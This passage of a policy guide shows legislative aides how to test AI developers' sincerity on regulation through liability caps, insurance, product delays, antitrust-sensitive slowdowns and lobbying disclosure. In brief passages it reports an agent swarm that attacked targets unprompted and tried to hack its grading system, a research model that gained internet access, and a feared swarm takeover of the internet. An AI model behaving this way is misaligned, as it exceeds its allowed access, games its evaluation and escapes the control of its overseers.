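Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges accordingly. If it can't, Shavell found, insurance makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium stays the same whatever the companies do. A developer that backs compulsory insurance should therefore also be willing to let the insurer's inspectors in.

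A bond is a simpler remedy. The company sets money aside with a third party, and victims can claim it even if the company has since collapsed or paid its other assets out to shareholders.

Who gains from such a requirement depends on how legislators write it. Under the usual kind of law that Shavell describes, a company needs insurance only for the part of the required sum that its own assets don't cover. If the sum were $50 billion, a developer with $500 billion would need no insurance. A developer with $5 billion would have to insure the other $45 billion, which would cost $45 million a year if the risk were 0.1%. The richer company could therefore support the requirement in order to burden the poorer one, but that motive would be hard to attribute to the poorer company if it also supported the requirement.

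Buying insurance voluntarily is an even stronger sign of sincerity. Shavell showed in 1986 that a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to insure itself fully. If it has $30,000 and might owe $100,000, 70% of the premium for full cover pays for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A developer that bought cover for catastrophes far beyond its own assets, when no law or customer required it, would be paying to protect strangers.

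### The nuclear industry's bargain

The American nuclear industry is the main precedent for an industry that accepted a powerful regulator but also wanted limits on its liability. Private companies could run reactors only with a federal licence. But the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports wide agreement from the beginning that utilities and reactor suppliers would not enter the business without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. Congress provided one in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the nuclear regulator by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), the act was meant to make sure that money was available for victims and to remove an obstacle to private investment.

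In return, the law requires reactor owners to take on all liability for damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless. Owners must buy the maximum available insurance for each site, currently $500 million. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $166 million per reactor. The total comes to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

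The industry's own share has grown. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the liability limit was $560 million. According to the opinion, the government would have paid $105 million of that.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a similar accident at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not give them.

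The industry still regards the cap as a condition for building new reactors. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argues in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that investment depends on certainty about liability. The industry could believe its reactors are safe and still need the cap, because lenders and shareholders may refuse to accept even a very remote chance of losing the company. But its acceptance of a regulator is poor evidence of sincere support, because regulation came in a package that made the business possible.

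A similar cap would be worth far more to a large AI developer. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, the trillion-dollar developer's expected payment would fall from $1 billion a year to about $16 million, less than 1% of the expected harm. AI companies would also find it harder to argue that they need a cap, because they have been selling models for years under ordinary liability law. A cap now would relieve them of a risk they have already chosen to take.

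### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Illinois shield

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release. A developer that met these conditions would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

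That is a much lower standard than negligence. A company is reckless if it ignores a serious risk it knows about, but it can be negligent just by failing to look for one. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune the bill set the bar "very low". The developer would also have written its own protocol, and could have redacted the published version to protect trade secrets.

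The conditions would have placed almost no burden on the main companies. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the European code of practice, which most of those companies had already signed.

The shield would also have covered the catastrophes for which lawsuits are most useful. Liability beyond the limit of a company's assets gives it no further incentive to be careful. A large developer could pay for damage between $1 billion and that limit, but the bill would have excused it unless it had been reckless. A person injured by a merely careless developer could have sued if ten people were injured, but not if 1,000 were.

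OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

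A month later OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the newsletter Transformer's account of written testimony by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer. She wrote that the company did not support the liability shield and had backed SB 3444 because the bill would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

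Parts of the bill fit that explanation. It accepted European, federal and other states' standards, and it would have lapsed if a federal law imposed overlapping requirements. But the shield was central to the bill. Publication was a condition of the shield rather than a requirement, so without the shield developers would have had no reason to comply. It is hard to see how a company could study such a bill and testify for it without having a view on its main effect.

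The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it never left committee. After three deadline extensions, it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a new version of SB 3261 that required outside audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks. New York's law had lost a similar requirement because of industry opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 became law in July. The law firm says that it also contains a "safe harbor", but this one lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent standard and is not a shield like SB 3444's.

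OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is what one would expect of a self-serving company, since the bill would have saved it money even without hurting rivals or improving its reputation. Its later retreat is only weak evidence of sincerity. By then the endorsement had caused outrage and experts had told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by dropping its support for the liability shield. Its support for compulsory audits is stronger evidence, although the criticism it faced for seeking immunity gave it an unusually strong reason to be seen backing a tougher bill.

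Anthropic's opposition to the bill also deserves less weight as evidence of sincerity. The bill would have protected Anthropic from liability too, and a company interested only in money would not normally oppose that. But the bill was unlikely to become law, and criticising it embarrassed Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic's support for liability for harm to children may also have carried little financial risk, because ChatGPT probably has many more young users than Claude.

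### Asking for a regulator without a shield

Philip Morris wanted tobacco regulation only if it could keep its protection from certain lawsuits, and the carbon-tax plan that ExxonMobil funded would have ended liability for emitters. Amodei's proposals for AI include no such protection. In a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, so victims could still sue a company for damages even if it had complied with AI legislation. He added that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety, which Shavell's analysis also implies. If a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, safety rules can require precautions that the fear of lawsuits would not prompt.

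A self-serving company in Anthropic's position would have been tempted to ask for the nuclear industry's terms. It could have offered to accept a regulator with blocking power in return for a cap on its liability. Anthropic did not ask for a cap, which is some evidence of sincerity. The evidence would be much stronger if Congress were offering a liability shield and Anthropic turned it down.

Amodei also asked for a weaker rule than strict liability. He wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is negligence. This keeps the law roughly as it is, so it adds no new cost. Earlier in the same essay, he wrote that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He should therefore expect a careful company to pay little under a negligence rule, and if he is right about the risks, strict liability would not cost it much either. An aide could ask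 why Anthropic prefers the weaker rule.

His proposal to apportion responsibility by fault could also greatly reduce what a developer pays. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to cause the $2 trillion catastrophe, and a court finds the terrorist 90% at fault and the developer 10%. If victims can collect the whole sum from either, the developer with $1 trillion loses everything. If the developer owes only its own share, it pays $200 billion, and the victims will probably never see the rest. The proposal therefore limits the liability Anthropic is accepting, though it is not a special favour to AI companies, since many American states already divide damages in a similar way.

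### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Munis names only OpenAI as a developer supporting the Illinois shield and only Anthropic as one opposing it. Google, Meta and Microsoft would also have benefited from the shield, perhaps more than OpenAI because they are richer. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since they could let OpenAI take the criticism and still be protected if the bill passed. Google and Meta, like OpenAI, had opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm, but they had many other objections to that bill.

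Some companies accept liability when it helps them sell. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to cover certain business customers if those customers were sued for copyright infringement over what a model had produced. These promises cost the companies money if the models infringe, so they are some evidence of how the companies judged that risk. But they protect paying customers, who could have gone elsewhere, and legislators are usually more concerned about people who never chose to deal with the company.

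### Sincere objections and evasion

A company can have good reasons to oppose a liability rule. Courts are slow, and years after an attack it may be impossible to prove how much a model contributed to it. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may decide that any precaution the company left out was obvious. Strict liability could make the developer of an open-weight model pay for harm caused by changes a stranger made to a copy of the model. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a developer could sincerely want a demanding safe harbour that specified which precautions to take. Ball's framework for private governance, for example, would give developers certified by private bodies some protection from lawsuits.

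Alternatives to lawsuits can also serve victims well. When Pennsylvania's governor recommended in 1979 that some families leave the area around Three Mile Island, insurance was already available to them under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adjusters advanced them money for living expenses.

An aide can test whether these objections are evasions by offering the company an alternative that costs it the same. If the company expects to pay $100 million a year under a liability rule and complains that the courts are too slow, the aide can ask whether it would pay the same amount into a fund that compensates victims quickly. Its answer will probably show whether it objects to the courts or to paying. If the company says a rule is badly drafted, the aide can ask it to propose its own wording, then check whether a careless developer would still have to pay.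 Under SB 3444, a careless developer usually would not have had to pay.

The answer may be harder to interpret if the substitute is a shared fund like the nuclear industry's, in which every reactor owner helps pay for one owner's accident. A careful AI developer might refuse to join to avoid paying for a careless rival's mistakes, while the rival might gladly accept. Before treating a refusal as evasion, the aide should ask whether the company would accept a fund that charged each developer according to its risk, as judged by someone the developer had not chosen.

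## Fourth test: delaying the firm's own products

Delaying a product costs a company sales immediately, while accepting liability costs it money only if something goes wrong. A delay therefore looks like one of the clearest sacrifices an AI developer can make. The cost varies widely depending on whether the company delays only its own product, backs a rule that delays everyone equally, or backs a rule that delays it more than its rivals.

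Suppose one developer will finish a new model on January 1, and its closest rival will finish an equally good one on April 1. The leader earns an extra $100 million for each month that nobody else sells a model as good.

| Arrangement | Leader releases | Rival releases | Leader's extra earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | January 1 | April 1 | $300 million |
| The leader chooses to wait two months | March 1 | April 1 | $100 million |
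| A law makes every developer wait two months | March 1 | June 1 | $300 million |
| A law bans models this capable until June 1 | June 1 | June 1 | Nothing |
| A law makes only the first developer to reach a new level wait two months | March 1 | April 1 | $100 million |

If a law makes everyone wait two months, the leader keeps its lead and gets the $300 million later, so its support for the law is weak evidence of sincerity. The ban until June gives the rival time to catch up. By backing it, the leader would give up $300 million, but the rival would give up very little. An aide therefore has to know which firm is ahead as well as what the rule requires.

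Waiting alone costs the leader $200 million, but it can stop at any time. While it waits, it also has a selfish reason to want a law that makes its rivals wait too, much like the firms in Swenson's history that already paid for pensions. The original delay is better evidence of sincerity than the support for a law that follows it.

With any real delay, an aide should ask whether the company chose it, who could verify it and what it cost.

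### Claude and the GPT-4 system card

*Decoding Intentions*, the CSET report that applied Quek's scheme to AI, asked similar questions about two companies in 2023. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not launch it as a product until March 2023. Anthropic said on its website that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up AI progress. The report called this a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic had given up possible revenue, and it classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost.

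OpenAI's signal was the GPT-4 system card, a long document describing the new model's dangers and how the company had tested for them. The report also treated the card as a costly signal, but argued that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch had set off what the report called "frantic corner-cutting" as competitors hurried to catch up.

Anthropic's delay was voluntary, but outsiders had only the company's word for the reason, and a company whose chatbot wasn't ready would also have held it back. It is also hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. In hindsight, it may have lost the chance to launch the product that made chatbots famous. But few people expected ChatGPT to be so successful, and OpenAI had presented it as a research preview. If Anthropic expected to lose only a few months of modest sales, the delay was a much smaller sacrifice than it now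 appears.

The restraint also did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving staff and early investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier.

The report caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by The New York Times, Altman told Toner that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* relays the Times's report that he then tried to remove her from the board. In November 2023 the board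 fired Altman, but he soon got his job back. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later said the conflict had reached a crisis after the paper, but that she and three other directors had fired him because, after years of dealing with him, they could no longer believe what he told them.

The dispute doesn't settle whether Anthropic's delay was sincere, but it suggests that R, the reputational gain from looking responsible, was already large in 2023. If a few pages in a policy paper could worry a chief executive that much, a self-serving company might well delay a product to earn the praise. The dispute also shows why an aide should check who is comparing the companies. Toner sat on the board of one of the two companies she compared, although that was the one she criticized.

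### Restricting Mythos and pausing training at OpenAI

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not release the model to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that the model was so good at cyberattacks that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models. It kept models of this class off general sale until June, and the government's export controls promptly shut down the ones it released then.

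No law required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. The partners could confirm how capable it was, but nobody outside the company could tell how many sales Anthropic had turned away. The loss was probably smaller than in a complete delay, because the partners were large organisations that Anthropic would want as customers. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for the next one, and a developer short of computing capacity might have limited access for that reason alone. Even so, many self-serving companies with the best model on the market would have sold it, so the restriction is moderate evidence of sincerity.

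OpenAI's pauses look less voluntary. In August it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In an earlier and worse failure, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of its agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack into the system that was grading them.

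A company that has just lost control of a model has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, since another escape could lead to lawsuits and investigations and drive away customers. Sincere and self-serving companies would both have paused in September, so the pause provides almost no evidence of sincerity, although it was probably the right decision.

The August pause is a little harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner, now commenting from outside the company, called it a positive sign. She argued that pacing the frontier means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Either kind of pause protects the public equally, but only a voluntary one is good evidence of what the company wants. Axios also lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head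 of ethics and its head of safety systems, which give the company an extra reason to look careful.

Outsiders could not easily have checked either pause. A firm that stops training one model can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments, so even a visitor to the data centre might have noticed nothing. Reusing the chips also reduces what the firm loses by pausing. OpenAI lost some progress on its best models for eleven days in September, but it would have had to spend part of that time repairing its containment anyway.

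### What Amodei asked for

In his two essays on pacing, Amodei asked for much longer delays than OpenAI or Anthropic has taken alone. In the one published on September 12, he argued for slowing down partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as developers used it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

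Amodei's plan had three parts: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who don't slow development. Coordination would slow it, and Amodei said this would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he was right, Anthropic would lose very little by supporting a coordinated slowdown, as in the case where every developer waits two months and the leader stays ahead.

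Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly on the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They gave up no more by agreeing than Amodei did. On November 29, Google DeepMind credited the leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted the industry to slow.

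Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of an earlier appeal. On June 4, Anthropic called on the world's main AI laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because although warning that its product may soon improve itself could excite investors, calling for a halt to development could just as easily frighten them.

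In the essay of November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times Anthropic does not do the right thing, and that it sometimes has less choice than outsiders can see.

In the essay, Amodei also writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some good practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works as he describes, each sacrifice brings Anthropic some talent and perhaps some customers, so an observer should subtract those gains when estimating how much the company gave up.

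### Six weeks and fourteen days

The November essay also announced self-imposed delays at Anthropic. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches.

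Amodei said that no incident lay behind the pretraining delay, which makes the delay a better signal than OpenAI's pause in September. But weeks earlier Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so its safety policy may have left it less choice than the essay implies. It was also under public pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and a statement by a coalition of critics that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. A company that cared only about its reputation might have looked for a visible concession to make at that moment.

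The embedded evaluators are well placed to see whether pretraining has started. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so a false claim about the delay would be riskier now than before Anthropic sold its shares. This constrains the company a little, but it could still change its mind in January.

How much the delay sets Anthropic back is harder to estimate. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other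 research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These figures measure different things, but they help set limits on the cost. Suppose the next model would earn Anthropic an extra $400 million a month. If its release slips by the full six weeks, the company loses about $550 million. If the researchers make up all but three days of the delay, it loses about $40 million. The loss would be smaller if some sales were only postponed, or if Anthropic earned money by using the idle chips to serve customers. It would be larger if a big customer switched permanently to Google.

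Diverting staff is a further sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the senior people who lead its work on capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A self-serving company would want some of that work done anyway, since a thief who copied its models could ruin its business. It is harder to explain moving the people who build the next product as self-interest, particularly if they don't return to that work after January.

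Anthropic's other new restriction applies to its own research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in work meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring such a waiting period of every frontier developer, and suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

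Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's policy contemptible. He calculates that even if the point of no return is six model generations away, the policy gives humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days. He argues that anybody on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay it, whatever competitors do.

Lifland's group is more welcoming, although it wants longer waits. It estimates the median effects as follows, assuming that developers apply the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research:

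| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer period is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would help. Lifland's colleagues warn that all these estimates are very uncertain.

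The gap between 14 days and 60 does not show that Amodei is a hypocrite. A sincere developer that waits alone loses ground to its competitors and may do little good, because they carry on. When everybody waits, the developer loses less and the public gains more, so it could honestly offer two weeks alone and three months together. But a self-serving leader would make the same offer. Because sincerity is a matter of degree, the 14 days are best treated as a minimum, showing that Anthropic is willing to accept at least the losses from a two-week delay. If it extended the delay to 60 days with no law in sight, that minimum would rise considerably.

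Anthropic will also decide which of its models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. Outsiders could check how its researchers use a new model only if they had access to its internal tools. Anthropic calls the policy an experiment.

The same ambiguity would matter more in a law. Amodei's proposal covers a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". That could mean greater than the developer's own earlier models, in which case every developer would wait, or greater than any existing model, in which case the leader would wait while its rivals caught up, as in the last row of the first table. An aide should ask Anthropic which meaning it would support. If Anthropic backed the second, which is harder on the leader, while believing it was ahead, that would be far better evidence of its sincerity than the essay is.

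### What the share price can show

On November 30 Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, and about 8% in early trading. That seems to suggest that the delay cost shareholders nothing and was therefore no sacrifice. The usual way to test such a claim is an event study, which estimates what a piece of news was worth from how far the share price moved beyond what the market as a whole would explain:

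abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of earlier prices. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rose 1% that day. The market then explains 1.5 percentage points of a 7% rise in the share price, leaving 5.5 points unexplained.

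Researchers then compare this with the share's usual daily movements. If its daily returns have a standard deviation of 5%, an abnormal move of at least 5.5% in either direction would happen by chance on more than a quarter of days. They would usually want a move of about 10% before feeling confident that the news caused it.

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate any of these numbers reliably, but that short history suggests large swings. The early price on Monday, $98.85, implies a Friday close of about $91.50. The shares had dipped below $83 that week, so they had recently climbed about 10% without any news of a delay. A researcher could borrow a β from similar companies, but would have to leave out Amazon, whose share price responds to news about Anthropic because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

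Other news also has to be ruled out. The essay appeared shortly before the market opened, so the first price on Monday reflected everything investors had learned since Friday. Nolan reports that rumours spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Investors might have seen such a breakthrough as valuable, or as a danger that could bring a government crackdown. If they feared that something had gone wrong, Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay may have reassured them. Google DeepMind's announcement on Sunday might also have moved the price.

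The essay itself announced a delay, a waiting period, a transfer of staff and a proposal for a law, and a single share price cannot show what investors thought of each. Competitors' share prices could help a little. If investors thought Anthropic had given away its lead, its rivals' shares should have risen while its own fell. If every AI developer's shares rose more than the overall market's movement explained, investors may have expected the whole industry to spend less on racing. These comparisons work best for companies that, unlike Google, earn most of their money from AI.

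Even a perfect event study would measure only what investors expected, but sincerity depends on what Anthropic's managers expected and would have been willing to lose. If they thought the shares would fall and went ahead anyway, the rise was luck and doesn't make the decision less sincere. If they expected investors to reward caution, they may have delayed to lift a share price that had just dipped below what the first buyers paid. A fall would have been just as ambiguous, because a self-serving company could have expected a rise and been wrong.

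A firm's share price is slightly more likely to rise after a self-serving delay than after a sincere one, because self-serving managers avoid delays that they expect to hurt the price. If the shares rise after 70% of self-serving delays and 50% of sincere ones, an aide who had put the probability of sincerity at 25% should lower it to about 19% after seeing a rise. Internal forecasts of the delay's cost, written before the announcement, would be much better evidence of whether the firm is sincere than the share price.

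### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, and Amodei saw that a coordinated slowdown might violate it. In September he wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions among AI companies "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, officials would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

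On September 18 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and triple damages, and that their complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

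According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or even an exemption. The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake. So a developer can avoid this kind of claim by delaying its own product or asking Congress to delay everyone's. Delaying its own product is also better evidence of sincerity than making a pact.

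The lawsuit adds to S, the cost of taking a public position. Amodei evidently expected some legal risk and published the essay anyway, which counts slightly in his favour. Companies that want to fix prices usually prefer secrecy, but openness doesn't prove innocence, because rivals can also coordinate through public statements, each announcing what it will do if the others follow.

A self-serving developer could have a strong motive to join a slowdown. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training mainly to keep up with each other. If both halve that spending, each saves $5 billion without losing customers to the other. Their customers get worse models than competition would have given them.

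Critics of the waiver suspect this motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, so an aide should get the proposed text and find out which companies support it. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

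The companies' defenders can reply that four American developers would make a weak cartel, because Meta and the Chinese developers could keep improving their models and take dissatisfied customers. Slowing down while those rivals remained free to continue would be risky for companies that cared only about money, and a slowdown that included the rivals would need a law. And if recursive self-improvement is as dangerous as Amodei believes, competition is part of the problem. In July senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

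Whether the companies need a waiver is disputed. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of legal protection and oversight. A company has a much better case for a waiver if it has tried those routes and can name a safety discussion they would not protect.

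An aide can also ask what the companies would discuss. Sharing test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour requires no agreement on prices, customers or spending. A pact on when to train or release models is more troubling, because a cartel would want to control that timing. The government could set it instead. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and companies that wanted a slowdown only for profit would have reason to resist giving officials that power.

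## Fifth test: disclosing lobbying and matching it to public statements

When a chief executive publishes an essay calling for regulation, the company's lobbyists are usually discussing the same subject with legislators in private. If the lobbyists ask for much less than the executive does, the essay overstated the company's support for regulation. An outsider could check this by comparing the two, but the law requires companies to disclose very little about what their lobbyists ask for.

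### What companies have to disclose

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports on their lobbying. The European Union's institutions keep a Transparency Register, which lobbyists must update every year.

| What an outsider might ask | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the company spend? | A quarterly total, to the nearest $10,000 | A yearly range |
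| On what subjects? | Issue areas, usually with bill numbers | The main laws and proposals |
| Whom did it meet? | The chamber or agency, but not the official | Commissioners, senior officials and members of Parliament publish their meetings |
| What position did it take? | No answer | Sometimes, in records of meetings |
| What wording did it propose? | No answer | Not in the register, but anyone can request documents that officials hold |
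| What did its trade associations want? | Associations report their own spending, but not their positions | The company lists its memberships |

An American lobbying report can show that a company lobbied on a bill, but not which side it was on. A company that spends $1 million trying to strengthen a bill and one that spends $1 million trying to defeat it could file identical forms. Companies also don't have to name staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying, which usually leaves out the chief executive.

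Outsiders can request documents from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act does not cover Congress. If a company emails a draft bill to a senator's office, the draft stays private unless somebody chooses to release it.

Election spending has separate rules. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, must name its donors. Some non-profit groups can spend on politics without naming their donors. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may show only the group's name.

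A company that publishes its positions and drafts is therefore doing more than the law requires. Suppose a company earns $30 million in goodwill from an essay supporting strict rules, while its lobbyists ask for an amendment that would save it $200 million and has a 20% chance of passing. The amendment is worth $40 million on average. Publishing the request would lose the company its goodwill and might cut the amendment's chances to 5%, for a total loss of $60 million. A company whose lobbyists ask for the same things as its essays might lose only $5 million, because opponents could see its opening offer. If openness earns either company $20 million, the consistent one gains $15 million by publishing and the inconsistent one loses $40 million.

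Publishing lobbying records therefore exposes companies whose lobbying contradicts their public statements, but it doesn't show which companies are sincere, because a self-serving company that openly asks for weak rules is also consistent.

### A method from climate policy

InfluenceMap, a London-based think tank, has spent about a decade comparing what companies say about climate change with what they ask governments to do. Its researchers collect evidence from company websites, social media, executives' speeches, financial filings, press reports and responses to CDP, a non-profit that surveys companies about the environment. They also use companies' submissions to official consultations, some of which they get through freedom of information requests.

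InfluenceMap divides climate policy into separate questions, such as carbon taxes and energy-efficiency standards. It scores each piece of evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support, using scientific advice and governments' proposals as the benchmark. A weighted average gives the company a score from 0 to 100. InfluenceMap scores the company's trade associations separately, giving more weight to closer ties, such as a seat on the board, and combines the two results into a grade from A+ to F. It also measures how actively the company lobbies, to distinguish a campaign from a few remarks.

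Averaging a company's public and private positions can hide the gap between them, which is more informative than the average for judging sincerity. Suppose a company's public statements average +1.5 and its private requests average −0.5. On a simple conversion to a 100-point scale, those scores become 87.5 and 37.5, and their average is 62.5. A company that mildly supported regulation both in public and in private, at +0.5, would also score 62.5, but it would have no gap, while the first company has a gap of 50 points.

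An aide can adapt the method as follows:

1. Collect the company's speeches, essays, consultation responses, testimony, letters and any draft text, and note the date and audience of each.
2. Split the subject into specific questions, such as who can block a model and which state laws survive.
3. Score each document on each question, using the company's most detailed public proposal as the benchmark.
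4. Compare public and private scores on the same question at about the same time.
5. Record the positions of its trade associations and political funds separately, and note any public disagreement.
6. Ask the company to explain the largest gaps.

The third step avoids a common objection to InfluenceMap's scores, that the benchmark assumes a view of what good policy is. For example, a company might oppose a carbon tax because it prefers emissions trading. AI has no scientific body with the standing of the UN's climate panel to supply a benchmark, but an aide checking for consistency can use the company's own statements instead.

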